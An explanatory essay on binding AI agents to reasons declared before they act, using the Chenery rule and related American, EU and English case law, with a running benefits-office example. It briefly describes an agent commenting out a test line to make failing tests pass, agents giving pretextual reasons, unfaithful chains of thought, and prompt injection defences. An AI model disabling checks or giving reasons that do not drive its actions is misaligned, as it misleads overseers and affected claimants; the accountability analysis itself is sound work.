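# Binding AI agents to reasons declared before they act

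## What the requirement is and what it is meant to achieve

A declaration requirement allows an AI agent to act only on reasons, or on a plan, that it has recorded beforehand. Its purpose is to make somebody answerable for what the agent does. The idea borrows from American administrative law. Under the Chenery rule, named after a Supreme Court case of the 1940s, a court reviewing a federal agency's discretionary decision considers only the grounds the agency gave when it made that decision. The rule for software would be stricter, since it could apply before the agent acts as well as at a later review.

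### Agents, harnesses and the missing reason

An AI agent is a language model working in a loop that acts on the world through software tools. *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle for agents that write software. Given a task, the model proposes a tool call, such as running a command or changing a file, then reads the result and chooses its next step. The model only produces text, and a tool call is a piece of that text in a fixed format. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives a simple example, made up of the name of a search tool and a query about a term from algebra. The ordinary software around the model, called the harness, runs the search and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The harness can also refuse a call. Any rule about what an agent may do has to be enforced somewhere, and the harness is the obvious place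 because the agent's actions pass through it.

Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Ping's essay for the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, describes the simplest way to get one, which is to add a phrase like "think step-by-step" to the request.

Harnesses commonly keep a log. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service whose log is an append-only record of everything that happened in a session, stored outside the harness so that it survives a crash. A reader can tell from such a log what an agent did, but not necessarily why. Bobadilla and colleagues imagine an agent that has to make a failing set of tests pass. It runs a command that turns line 22 of a test file into a comment, so that the computer skips the line, and then it runs the tests. The agent might have been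 trying something out or switching off a check that its code could not pass, and the command would be the same in either case.

*From Evidence to Action* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent should refund a charge only on evidence that the charge is a duplicate, is still eligible for refund and has the right amount. The agent might successfully issue a refund that the rules allow without first establishing any of this. The record of its steps shows what information it had but does not establish what the model relied on.

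The log often includes the model's chain of thought, but that text may not contain the model's reasons for each call. The model is not required to state them there, and Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, warn that a chain of thought is not guaranteed to accurately reflect how the model generated its calls.

### What a declaration can look like

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI agent that may suspend a payment when a claimant's monthly income exceeds 1,200. The agent opens a claimant's file, finds an income of 1,450, declares that as its reason and suspends the payment. When the claimant complains, the office adds that the claimant had also failed to report a move. If the address history was in the same file, a log of actions alone can't show whether the move played any part, because it records only that the agent opened the file and suspended the payment,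 which fits either reason.

The agent could declare a rationale, meaning a sentence of prose such as "income of 1,450 exceeds the limit of 1,200". Rationales are easy to produce, but because they can express anything, ordinary software can check very little about them. EPISTEME, the harness that Bobadilla and colleagues built, rejects a rationale shorter than 20 characters and otherwise leaves its content for human readers to check.

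A typed label allows less of that freedom, but a machine can check it. EPISTEME makes the model choose one of seven types for every command. Three cover commands that only read (collecting information, testing a hypothesis, verifying finished work), and four cover commands that change something (setup, a lasting change, a reversal, cleanup). The harness compares the files before and after the command, and if a command with a read-only label has changed a file, the label was false. A benefits office might have labels for "income over limit" and "unreported move", and its harness could look up the income figure itself before allowing a suspension.

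The declaration can also be an executable plan, a program that the harness then runs. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how this works in CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind. One model takes the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python. An interpreter executes the plan and makes the tool calls. When the plan needs something out of an untrusted document, a second model with no access to tools extracts it and hands back a value, which the interpreter stores along with a note of where it came from. Google DeepMind designed CaMeL against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, so accountability was not the aim. But the arrangement has an obvious bearing on it. For the benefits office the plan might be three lines:

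```
income = read_income(claimant)
if income > 1200:
    suspend_payment(claimant)
```

This program contains no stated reason for the suspension, but a reader can see which condition the suspension depends on and what information the program never uses.

### Three ways to make it bind

A declaration does not bind an agent if the agent can ignore it or its owner can later replace it. One way to make it binding is to disregard later reasons, as American courts do. Under the rule as the Supreme Court restated it in 2020, an agency may elaborate on the reason it originally gave but may not provide new ones (Brandes, 2026, *Record Sufficiency*). In the benefits case, the reviewer would ignore the unreported move and consider only whether the income justified the suspension. The office could produce the payslips behind the 1,450 figure, because they elaborate on the declared reason. If the payslips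 showed that the figure included a one-off back payment which the rules exclude, the suspension would be overturned, even if the claimant really had moved without telling anyone. The office could still start a new decision about the move, with its own declaration, and the claimant could respond to that. The weakness of this method is that it does nothing until somebody complains, and by then the claimant has gone without the money.

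Another way is to refuse undeclared actions. EPISTEME's harness blocks any command that lacks a type or a reason and returns an error message, so the model has to try again. Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, propose a broader rule of "no durable state change without a TRACE record", where the record sets out a claim, the evidence for it and a verdict. They contribute a format and a set of procedures, and leave a full trial to future work. Refusal would have little effect on the benefits dispute. The agent did declare a reason, so the suspension would go through, and by the time the office brings up the move some weeks later, there is no action left to refuse. The harness can still provide a dated entry that doesn't mention a move. That is awkward for the office, but a sympathetic reviewer could accept the second reason anyway.

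The most mechanical option is to run only the declared program. The three lines above test one figure and never read an address, so the move cannot have triggered the suspension. The office's second reason is therefore false as an explanation of why the payment stopped, though it might still be a good reason to stop it. A reviewer who cares only about the right outcome could uphold the suspension on that ground unless a rule about later reasons prevented it. If the office wants to suspend payments over unreported moves, its agent has to declare and run a different program that tests the address.

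An office can combine these methods, and the benefits case suggests that it should. It would run only the declared program, which limits what could have triggered the action, and disregard any reasons offered later, so that only the declared reasons count as justification.

### What it takes for someone to be answerable

Writers on AI accountability, including Brandes, often start from a definition that Bovens offered for European public bodies in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be informal, and the forum need not impose them every time, but Bovens insists that they be possible, because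 that possibility separates being held to account from merely handing over information. Transparency is not enough either. If an office published every declaration its agent made but no particular body had the job of examining them, nobody would be accountable in this sense.

When an agent suspends a payment, the actor has to be a person or an organisation rather than the agent, here presumably the benefits office. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026), which applies the same definition to AI, points out that nobody can sue or imprison an AI system or make it feel remorse. The agent's declaration is part of the office's account of itself.

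Bovens also treats accountability as retrospective, with actors answering to a forum after they act. On this view, a declaration made before the act gives a tribunal something to compare with what the agent then did, but does not itself amount to accountability. The case for such a declaration is strongest where nobody can watch the decisions as they happen. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that in law, reason-giving partly makes up for the public's limited ability to oversee its agents in real time, and suggests that legal institutions of this kind could be a blueprint for overseeing AI systems.

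### The five conditions

The argument for the requirement is that a forum can judge the office's conduct only if it has an account of that conduct, and that a declaration provides a usable account if it is specific, governing, fixed, reviewed and consequential.

A declaration is specific only if it rules out some actions. For example, "Income of 1,450 exceeds the limit of 1,200" would not permit suspending a claimant who earns 900. "Suspended in line with office policy" is too vague because it would permit anything, and no fact about the claimant could show it to be mistaken.

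To be governing, the declared reason has to control the action. If the file had shown an income of 1,100, the agent would have left the payment alone. A different agent might suspend people because they have complained before, then write down an income figure that happens to be over the limit. Its declaration would be specific and true, but a tribunal that relied on it would be examining the wrong reason. This condition is the hardest to verify for a prose rationale, because models' written reasoning can be an inaccurate account of what drove their answers.

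A declaration is fixed if nobody can replace it later. Otherwise, each time the claimant refutes a reason, such as the income figure, the office can cite another, such as the move. A declaration is reviewed if someone able to judge it does so. In this case, the reviewer needs access to the income records, knowledge of the benefit rules, and enough time to look. A declaration is consequential if the office acts when it turns out to be bad, by restoring the payment, compensating the claimant, or taking away the agent's power to suspend payments.

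The methods of binding cover these conditions unevenly. Disregarding later reasons makes a declaration fixed. Refusing undeclared actions guarantees only that a declaration exists, and that declaration may fail all five conditions. Running only the declared program does the most to make the declaration governing, since the agent takes no action outside the program. But a one-line program that suspended the payment without testing anything would also govern the action, and it would contain no reason for a reviewer to assess. No harness can provide a competent reviewer or a real consequence, so an institution has to provide them.

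### Proposals that come close

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that administrative law has lessons for people who delegate governance tasks to AI systems. Such tasks include setting the thresholds at which a company must evaluate a model for danger, or deciding where to send its limited staff of safety testers. Courts often cannot tell whether an expert agency got the answer right, but they can check whether it gave reasons and considered the evidence, and they demand the true reasons rather than plausible justifications made up afterwards. Caputo argues that requiring reasons from AI systems would help people understand their decisions, or at least give "a partial guarantee" that the systems chose in a socially acceptable way. For allocating testers, Caputo suggests explanations together with human sign-off on very large shifts.

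Caputo's proposal centres on the legal idea, and its sign-off brings in a reviewer, but it does not make the declared reasons binding. Caputo does not propose that software refuse an action with no declared reason, or that a reviewer disregard a reason that arrives late. A later article, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), focuses more on whether the reasons are real. It considers a system that denies a benefit claim and cites factors that did not determine the outcome. Caputo suggests checking the citations against the record and testing claims about what drove a decision against the system's behaviour in similar cases. For the benefits agent, that would mean giving it the same file with an income of 1,100 and seeing whether it still suspends the payment. This would test the governing condition, but only after the agent has started handling real claims.

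Desai and Riedl's proposal comes closest on timing. Explanations of AI behaviour usually come after the event, but Desai and Riedl propose that an agent also explain its understanding of the task before any action it cannot reverse, so that the user can correct it. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to get an urgent document to an office by nine the next morning and sets no price limit, and the agent spends $150 on the most expensive courier. An explanation beforehand would have given the user a chance to set a limit. The explanation is meant to get the user a better result. The claimant in the benefits case is not the user and would never see it. The proposal also does not hold the agent to its explanation. Desai and Riedl offer it as something companies should consider, and they doubt that an explanation should carry legal liability, because it may not match how the system works.

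Ping asks what a government AI tool would have to do to satisfy the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which American courts review federal agencies. The tool's decisions must fit the evidence, and it must explain them in enough detail that another model or a person could in theory replicate the result. The explanations must also have "fidelity to the actual reasoning process", since under the Chenery rule agencies generally cannot defend a decision with after-the-fact justifications. This standard is demanding, and its last part is close to the governing condition. Ping then measures chain-of-thought prompting against the standard and finds the method still in its infancy, in part because models sometimes reason toward one answer and switch to another at the last minute. A harness that ran only a declared program would prevent that failure, but Ping writes about the quality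 of explanations and does not consider constraining the action itself.

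## Why later reasons do not count when courts review public agencies

The Chenery rule is narrower than a duty to give reasons in advance. American courts have given several separate justifications for the rule, and some apply to software better than others.

### The Chenery litigation

The Supreme Court case *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943) was about shares in Federal Water Service Corporation, which owned water, gas and electricity businesses. The company was reorganising under a 1935 statute and needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets. C. T. Chenery and the other managers controlled the company through a special class of voting stock. Their first three plans gave that class a share in the new company, but the managers withdrew these plans after the SEC objected. Their fourth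 plan, in March 1940, gave the voting stock nothing and gave nearly all of the new company to holders of the preferred stock.

Meanwhile, between November 1937 and June 1940, the managers bought 12,407 of the 159,269 preferred shares through brokers. They admitted that they did this to protect their position in the company. They paid about $328,000 for stock that would have had a book value of about $1.16 million after the reorganisation.

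The SEC found no fraud or concealment and accepted that the managers had paid a fair price. But it decided that managers of a company in reorganisation are in a position of trust and must not trade in its stock. It ordered them to surrender their shares at cost plus 4 per cent interest, while the other preferred shareholders received stock in the new company. The SEC based its decision on principles that judges had developed in earlier cases, and claimed to be doing only what a court would have done.

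Justice Frankfurter, writing for four of the seven justices who took part, found that the earlier cases did not go that far. Courts did not forbid directors to buy their company's stock merely because they were directors. By then the SEC's lawyers had a better argument, that managers control the timing and terms of a reorganisation and that the SEC knew from long experience what this made possible. Frankfurter agreed that the SEC could have relied on such considerations, but it had not done so in its order, and the Court judged the order by "what the Commission did, not by what it might have done". It sent the case back to the SEC (a remand). Justice Black, in dissent, thought the SEC had already made its grounds clear enough and that the Court was only asking for more words.

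Frankfurter was careful not to supply the missing reason himself. Nine days before the decision, he wrote to Chief Justice Stone, agreeing that a general SEC rule against such trading would have made the case totally different (Frankfurter, 1943). He preferred to convey this "by innuendo", in case the SEC took a plain statement as a hint to issue such a rule.

The SEC issued no general rule. The reorganised company asked to give the managers stock on the same terms as everyone else, and in February 1945 the SEC refused again. This time it relied on the 1935 statute and its own experience. The SEC reasoned that managers who are buying stock have a motive to keep the price low, and that during a reorganisation they also have the means, because they draw up the plan, control the accounts and dividends, and learn early what the SEC thinks. Nobody could realistically prove that a particular manager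 had not used these powers selfishly, so the managers' good faith made no difference.

In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld this second order. Justice Murphy, who had dissented in 1943, wrote that the SEC had "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", and that it was free to do so because the earlier decision had rejected its reasons but left the result open. Justice Jackson dissented in an opinion filed that October, which Frankfurter joined. Jackson objected that the order, the evidence and the statute had not changed, and that the managers had broken no rule in force when they bought the shares. He also mocked the majority for deferring to the SEC's accumulated experience with a problem that the majority itself said the SEC had never faced.

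The managers won in 1943 but still lost their profit, because the Chenery rule let the SEC make the same decision again for better reasons. The Court did review the second order, asking whether evidence supported it and whether it fell within the statute.

### What the rule covers

Murphy wrote that the rule applies to judgements only the agency may make, and that a court must assess them "solely by the grounds invoked by the agency". The agency must also state its grounds clearly enough that the judges do not have to guess.

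The rule applies only to judgements that the agency alone may make. This limit comes from the 1943 case, where the Supreme Court compared agencies with lower courts. An appeal court will affirm a lower court that reached the right result for a wrong reason, because it would be wasteful to send the case back when the appeal court can supply the right reason itself. It cannot do this when the result depends on a fact that only a jury may find. Frankfurter applied the same reasoning to policy choices that Congress has given to an agency. The rule therefore rarely matters when the law required the agency's action, since a bad explanation for that action is usually harmless.

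If the benefits office *may* suspend a payment when income exceeds 1,200, somebody has to judge whether to do it, and a tribunal that supplied a better reason would be making the office's decision for it. But if the office *must* suspend the payment, the tribunal can check the income itself. Many of the tasks software agents do are like this second case. When an agent writes a program to sort a list, a reviewer can test whether it works, whatever rationale the agent wrote beforehand, and so has less need of that rationale.

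An agency may elaborate on its original reason, but courts interpret that permission narrowly. The Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) concerned DACA, a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children and let them apply for permission to work. In September 2017 the acting head of the department, Elaine Duke, ended the programme, giving as her only reason that it was unlawful. A district court found the explanation inadequate and gave the department 90 days to provide a fuller one. Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, could have made a new decision without being limited to Duke's reason, provided she followed the procedures for a new decision. Instead she let Duke's decision stand and expanded the explanation. She repeated that DACA was unlawful, added that its legality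 was at least doubtful, and gave policy reasons, such as a preference for leaving the matter to Congress.

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, considered only the agency's original reason, that the programme was illegal. He treated even doubts about its legality as a new reason, because an agency with doubts can choose to do nothing, while one that has concluded the programme is unlawful presumably has to act. Justice Kavanaugh argued in a partial dissent that the rule against late reasons applies to lawyers in court, not to the head of the agency. The majority answered that the problem is "the timing, not the speaker".

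By that standard, the benefits office could not defend its suspension by saying that the claimant's income had been uncertain. That is a different reason from income being over the limit, and it might justify asking for payslips but might not justify stopping payments.

### How courts apply it now

The normal remedy is still remand, and the Supreme Court enforced it in *Harry C. Calcutt, III v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2023). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, had removed the former head of a Michigan bank from office, barred him from banking and imposed $125,000 in penalties. An appeals court found two legal errors in the FDIC's decision but upheld the sanctions after reviewing the record itself and concluding that the evidence was sufficient. The justices reversed in an unsigned opinion. Willamette Law Online's *Calcutt v. Federal Deposit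 Insurance Corporation* (2023) quotes them as saying that remand is the proper course "except in rare circumstances". Even the government's lawyers, who had won in the appeals court, agreed that the case should have gone back to the FDIC.

The appeals court in *Calcutt* had thought that sending the case back to the agency would be an empty formality. The justices accepted that a court may skip this step when there is "not the slightest uncertainty" about what the agency would do (quoted in Nicholas Bagley, *Chenery in the Trenches*, Yale Journal on Regulation). They kept the exception narrow, giving the example of an action that the law required. They did not regard the outcome in *Calcutt* as certain, because whether to punish a banker, and how severely, is a matter of judgement. The Court softened this a little in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), a dispute about flavoured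 e-cigarettes, when it declined to read *Calcutt* as abolishing the separate statutory instruction that judges consider whether an agency's error did any harm.

Courts also apply the rule to very short explanations. In one case, a hospital had filed an adverse report about a doctor with the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register. After failing to get the report removed, the doctor asked the Department of Health and Human Services to reconsider in light of documents he had obtained through litigation. The department answered in one sentence that he was "not eligible for additional administrative review". When he sued, its lawyers told the appeals court that the department had examined the documents and rejected his request on the merits.

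In *Doe v. United States Department of Health and Human Services*, Judge Oldham (2026) judged the department only on the one-sentence reason it had given. That sentence was untrue, because the department's own guidebook promised people in the doctor's position either a confirmation of the old decision or a revised one. The court revived his claim and sent the case back, but did not order anyone to remove the report. This case is the closest of these to an AI agent's rationale, which may also be a single sentence. The department's sentence was specific enough for a judge to check and find false.

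### Questions with one right answer

Judges are now unsure whether the rule still covers disputes about what a statute means. Under the Chevron doctrine, American courts deferred for forty years to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves which reading is best. If they agree with the agency's reading, there seems little point in sending the case back just because the agency defended it badly.

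The D.C. Circuit, an appeals court that hears many challenges to federal regulations, considered this problem in *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (2026). Environmental groups had challenged a 2020 rule about when owners of power plants and other sources of air pollution can modify them without a permit. They argued that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had relied on its freedom under Chevron to choose among readings of the Clean Air Act, so it could not now defend its choice as the best reading. Judge Henderson replied that it was "far from certain" that the Chenery rule applied to the case, and that there was reason to think it no longer covers pure questions of statutory meaning. The court left the question open, found that the EPA had already presented its reading as the best one when it issued the 2020 rule, and denied the petitions.

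*Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (2026), a commentary from the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity Foundation, describes other courts that have raised the same point. In a case about the financial technology company MoneyLion, a judge concluded that the Chenery rule does not limit the arguments a court may consider about a statute's meaning. In a shipping company's case, Judge Moss was more cautious, noting that the Supreme Court has not addressed the question. He thought judges must at least ask whether the agency has anything left to do once the court has interpreted the statute.

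An exception for pure questions of law would probably not have changed the original *Chenery* decision. The SEC had made a legal error by misreading the earlier cases, but correcting it did not settle what should happen to the managers' shares. That still required a policy judgement about managers who trade during a reorganisation, and Congress had given that judgement to the SEC.

### Whether the justifications carry over to a machine

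Lawyers disagree about why the rule exists. It is older than the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which does not mention it. Some judges have said that they cannot review a decision without the agency's own reasons. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, doubts this, because the same judges routinely supply reasons on behalf of Congress and the lower courts.

Stack's own explanation of the Chenery rule rests on the nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress may give an agency the power to make binding decisions only if the statute contains a standard for the agency to follow. Stack argues that the doctrine once also required the statute to make the agency state its grounds for using the power, a requirement lawyers have largely forgotten. On this view, the Chenery rule enforces that requirement.

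No constitutional doctrine of this kind limits what a private deployer, meaning the organisation that puts an agent to work, may delegate to software. But the structure is similar, because the deployer gives the agent more discretion than it can spell out in advance and could let the agent use that discretion only on stated grounds. A legislature could also impose this condition. Stack's argument does not oblige either of them to do so, and a deployer, unlike Congress, can instead narrow an agent's permissions in an afternoon without passing a statute.

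Another justification is that Congress gave the decision to the agency, so neither the judges nor the agency's lawyers should make it. According to Stack, the rule offers some assurance that accountable officials have themselves adopted the grounds for the decision.

When a machine makes the decision, this argument supports nearly the opposite conclusion. When the benefits agent writes that an income of 1,450 exceeds the limit, no official has adopted that reason. The official who later brings up the unreported move may be the only accountable person to have given a reason, and the rule would exclude it. The office could fix this by having an official approve the possible grounds in advance, for example by signing off on the typed labels or the three-line program. The agent's declaration would then record that it had applied a ground a person had already adopted. Without some step like that,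 the ownership argument gives little support to a rule that binds the office to its agent's words.

The argument from notice is stronger. In the DACA case, the Supreme Court said that requiring a new decision for new reasons lets the parties and the public respond fully and in good time. This benefit does not depend on who or what wrote the reasons. A claimant who learns that the payment stopped because of an income of 1,450 can send in payslips the same day. But the claimant must receive the reasons. The doctor in the Fifth Circuit case at least got a reply that he could challenge, whereas an agent's declaration may be stored in a log that only the deployer reads.

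Nielsen gave her additional reasons nine months after Duke's decision, when three courts had already found flaws in the original explanation. The majority objected to making litigants and judges chase a moving target. That problem is, if anything, greater with machines, because a language model can write another plausible reason for the same suspension in seconds, while a cabinet secretary at least has to sign a memorandum.

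Remand is also a weaker remedy when an agent can produce new reasons with little effort. The SEC took two years to decide the managers' case again and had to write a much more thorough opinion. If a tribunal sent a suspension back to the benefits office, the office could rerun its agent and return within the hour with a new declaration and the same result. The rule might change very little if a deployer copied it without adding some penalty for losing.

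### Europe and England

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU legal acts to state their reasons. The EU's Court of Justice has held that people should in principle receive the reasons together with a decision against them, and that an institution cannot make up for missing reasons by giving them for the first time in court. The American rule limits what judges may consider on review, whereas the European duty applies to the act itself. A deployer following the European model would treat a missing reason as a defect even if the action could be defended on other grounds.

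English judges are slightly more lenient about later reasons. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (Court of Appeal, 1995), the council had refused to house a family that had left its home in Greece. The council's letter said it was not satisfied that the family had suffered the harassment it described. Once the case was in court, an officer swore that the real ground was that the family could reasonably have stayed in that home. The court rejected the new reason. It held that later evidence may clarify the stated reasons and, in exceptional cases, correct or add to them, for instance where someone has accidentally left out a word, but may not fundamentally alter them.

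The English approach assumes that whoever wrote the original reasons, such as a council officer, can testify about what they meant and be cross-examined. When a deployer asks a model afterwards why it suspended a payment, the model works from the log and whatever else the deployer gives it, and it may generate a new explanation instead of reproducing the original one. The exception for late corrections is therefore harder to justify for agents, unless the log itself shows the mistake.

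### Reasons at the time and reasons beforehand

The Chenery rule, Article 296 and *Ermakov* all concern the reasons an authority gives when it decides, and none of them requires it to declare those reasons beforehand. The SEC's officials could have settled on a result and then drafted the opinion without breaking the Chenery rule, so long as the opinion accompanied the order. The closest equivalent to a prior declaration in American practice is the proposal that an agency usually has to publish for comment before it issues a regulation. The agency may still change its mind after reading the comments, and a court then examines the reasons it gave for the final version.

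Requiring an agent to state its reason before the harness carries out a tool call gives someone the chance to stop the action, which matters most when nobody can reverse it. The managers' dispute lasted for years, but the SEC could still decide afterward who got which shares. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file, a reviewer who later finds its reason inadequate can't restore the file by sending the decision back.

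Requiring an AI agent to declare its reason first also creates a problem that public agencies mostly do not have, because the agent can then do something different from what it declared. An agency's order usually is the action, and the same document can contain the reasons. A reason given before the action can also have been written after the choice. If a model writes a command and then adds the reason underneath in the same message, the harness receives both before anything happens. The harness can therefore confirm that the reason came before the action, even though the model wrote the command first.

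The Chenery cases therefore give a deployer good grounds for refusing to let later reasons replace the ones its agent recorded, but much weaker grounds for requiring the agent to record them before it acts. The case for that requirement depends on whether the reasons an agent states beforehand have any effect on what it does next, and American judges have never had to answer that question about an agency.

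## What critics say the rule costs and fails to deliver

Many administrative lawyers, including judges who have had to apply the Chenery rule, doubt that its benefits justify its burdens even for human decision-makers. Some of their objections don't apply to AI agents, because they depend on how long officials take to reconsider a case and how much work it takes them to write reasons.

### Good reasons that arrive late

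Richard Murphy, a law professor at Texas Tech University, argues in *Chenery Unmasked* (2012) that the rule is wrong to exclude every later reason, because relying on one is sometimes sensible. He also argues, against Stack, that the Constitution does not require the rule. In his view, judges invented it to make agencies act responsibly and to save the courts' time, so they are free to relax it.

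Judge Patricia Wald of the D.C. Circuit had similar doubts. In a passage that *Chenery Unmasked* quotes, she wrote that if she were to relax any part of the demand for reasoned decisions, it would be the ban on new explanations from government lawyers, which excludes an explanation even when it "may be a winner". The Federalist Society's *Panel Discusses Merits of Chenery* reports that a panellist named Wright argued that a private party often has one team of lawyers comment on a proposed regulation and hires another for the appeal. The second team tends to write better briefs, so what looks like a new reason from the agency may only be a clearer reply to a clearer objection.

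Murphy would replace the ban with a "rule-of-reason approach". Shapiro and Murphy (2016), in *Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable*, turn this approach into a specific test for regulations. An agency could defend a regulation with a new reason if that reason rests on information the public could examine while the agency was making the regulation. They did not design the test for individual decisions, but it gives a sensible result in the benefits case. The office could cite the unreported move only if it had shown the claimant the address records and invited a reply before suspending the payment. It did neither, so the tribunal would still ignore the move.

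Murphy's other argument is that courts already evade the rule. *Chenery’s Contemporaneous Rationale Principle and Chenery Cheating* describes judges looking for ways around it, whether or not they admit it. Shapiro and Murphy's main example is remand without vacatur, in which a court finds the agency's explanation defective but leaves the regulation in force while the agency writes a better one. In practice, a later reason rescues the earlier action. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that decided the doctor's case, accepts a more open exception. When an agency relied on several findings and some were wrong, the court sends the case back only if there is a "significant chance" that the agency would have decided differently without the errors. A judge who simply likes a decision has the same motive to rescue it as one who finds the rule too strict, so these evasions do not show that the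 rule is too strict.

The rule protects against lax review like the Supreme Court's in 1935, when it would uphold a regulation if anyone could reasonably conceive of facts to support it. Shapiro and Murphy quote Richard Pierce's observation that this test demanded almost nothing of an agency except "a lawyer with enough creativity" to think of a plausible justification. An office with a language model would always pass it. Shapiro and Murphy's own test is much stricter, but a long enough file will contain some fact in favour of most decisions.

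Another reply to Murphy is that the rule holds administrations politically accountable for their choices, which is how Eidelson, writing in the Yale Law Journal, reads the DACA decision and a case about the census. An administration that says the law requires it to end a programme avoids blame for wanting to end it. If it could then defend the decision in court on policy grounds, it would never have had to defend those grounds to the public. Shapiro and Murphy's test does not address this problem, because a fact can be in the public record without any official having taken responsibility for acting on it.

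Phillips and Moffa (2026), in *Regulatory History and Judicial Review*, propose a compromise that would keep the ban on later reasons but let an agency prove its original ones with internal memoranda and emails from the time, even if its published explanation left them out. For an AI agent, the obvious equivalent of those records is the log, including the chain of thought. But suppose the chain of thought mentions the income, the address, a missing signature and an earlier complaint, and the agent then declares only the income. If everything in the log counted, the office could wait for the claimant's objections and then rely on whichever of the four reasons had survived, so the declaration would no longer be fixed in any useful sense.

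### Whether sending a case back changes anything

A court that applies the rule strictly may still achieve little if the agency repeats its decision, as the SEC did with the managers' shares. In *To the Chevron Station*, Schuck and Elliott (1990) found that agencies made major changes after 40 per cent of remands in cases from the 1980s. They noted that writers on administrative law mostly assume a court's ruling controls what the agency does next.

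The Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review* reports that figure alongside a recent case involving the Postal Regulatory Commission. The D.C. Circuit had found flaws in how the commission set prices for services that compete with private carriers. The commission adopted the same formula again with a revised analysis, and the court upheld it.

Studies of individual claims are closer to the benefits case, and their results vary widely. Walker and Saywell's *Remand and Dialogue* (2021) used freedom-of-information requests to trace what immigration authorities did with 213 cases that appeals courts had sent back. The immigrant won at least some relief in 108 cases (50.7 per cent), although some judges had refused to remand such cases because they feared that the authorities would deny relief again. The immigrant lost outright in 44 cases (20.7 per cent), nine of them after failing to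 appear. Most of the other 61 had closed without a clear winner or were still pending. Disability claimants did better. *Disability Programs* (2007), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that 66 per cent of those whose cases the courts sent back to the Social Security Administration between 1995 and 2005 went on to receive benefits.

The least encouraging results concern veterans' benefits. Ridgway and Ames (2018), in *Misunderstanding Chenery and the Problem of Reasons-or-Bases Review*, examined the court that hears appeals from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which has the final say on benefits within the Department of Veterans Affairs. The court sends back almost 80 per cent of cases, usually because the board did not explain its decision well enough. Ridgway and Ames report that, of 225 disputed issues the court returned in early 2011, veterans went on to win only 32 (14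 per cent) on the evidence the board had when it first ruled against them.

These results differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Veterans eventually won on 92 of the 225 issues, or 41 per cent, but 60 of those wins came with evidence added to the file after the court's ruling. The immigration and disability figures do not separate such cases. Social Security officials told GAO that claimants' disabilities may change during a long appeal, which could account for some of the awards. So many people had good outcomes after remand, but often because it kept the file open rather than because anyone reasoned better the second time. None of the studies shows how the same people would have fared if the judges had decided their cases themselves.

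Walker and Saywell defend remand mainly because it can help people who never reach a court. Appeals courts decide about 5,000 immigration cases a year, while the immigration authorities issue nearly 300,000 final decisions. If a remand leads the authorities to correct a rule or retrain their staff, everyone in the same position benefits, and officials at several agencies described issuing guidance and holding training after court rulings. Ridgway and Ames looked for a similar effect among veterans and did not find it. The share of issues on which the board granted benefits stayed between 12 and 15 per cent every year from 2005 to 2016. Ridgway and Ames want the court to review ordinary disputes of fact on the merits and to keep the Chenery rule for questions of policy.

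Glicksman and Hammond (2017), in *Agency Behavior and Discretion on Remand*, suspect that when a court rules against an agency and sends the decision back, the agency has almost as much discretion as it had before, unless the court gives a specific and enforceable order. Revesz (2018), in *Voluntary Remands*, describes agencies asking a court to return a challenged policy so that they can reconsider it, which effectively ends the court's part in the case. Courts routinely agree, and Revesz warns that agencies may use the procedure opportunistically. Bourns and Sheffner (2017), in *Social Security Litigation in Federal Courts*, found that about 15 per cent of disability appeals to the federal district courts go back to Social Security in this way each year.

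### Defensive paperwork

The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to give only a "concise general statement" of a regulation's basis and purpose, but that phrase has come to mean much more in practice. In a recent example from Caputo, the Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change one number in its air quality standard for fine particles, processed 700,000 comments and published a 200-page preamble. Caputo calls the accumulated cost of such procedures a "scrutability tax". Each requirement makes a decision easier to review, but together they make government slower and harder for outsiders to follow.

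The Chenery rule contributes to this, because an agency that cannot add reasons later has to anticipate every question a judge might ask. Even that may not be enough. Phillips and Moffa describe a 2023 SEC regulation on share buybacks that contained 30 pages of changes to regulations and forms and 179 pages of justification and replies to comments. An appeals court still found the analysis inadequate. Phillips and Moffa also collect studies of how often agencies lose. In environmental and labour cases from 1996 to 2006, individual judges voted against the agency about 36 per cent of the time when someone challenged its decision as arbitrary. In a sample of challenged environmental regulations from 1972 to 2022, about 45 per cent failed.

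Those rates cover only decisions that someone challenged, but they explain why agencies are nervous. The extra pages do not seem to protect them. In earlier work, Moffa found that regulations with longer preambles were no more likely to survive in court. The pages may still help, since agencies presumably write most when they expect a lawsuit.

Scholars call the resulting slowdown ossification, and they disagree about how bad it is. Phillips and Moffa think it is serious, but they cite a study by Yackee and Yackee of federal regulation from 1950 to 1990 that found the evidence for a serious or widespread problem "mixed and relatively weak". Pierce replied that ossification is real. Stack defends long preambles because they tell the public what a regulation means and how the agency will apply it.

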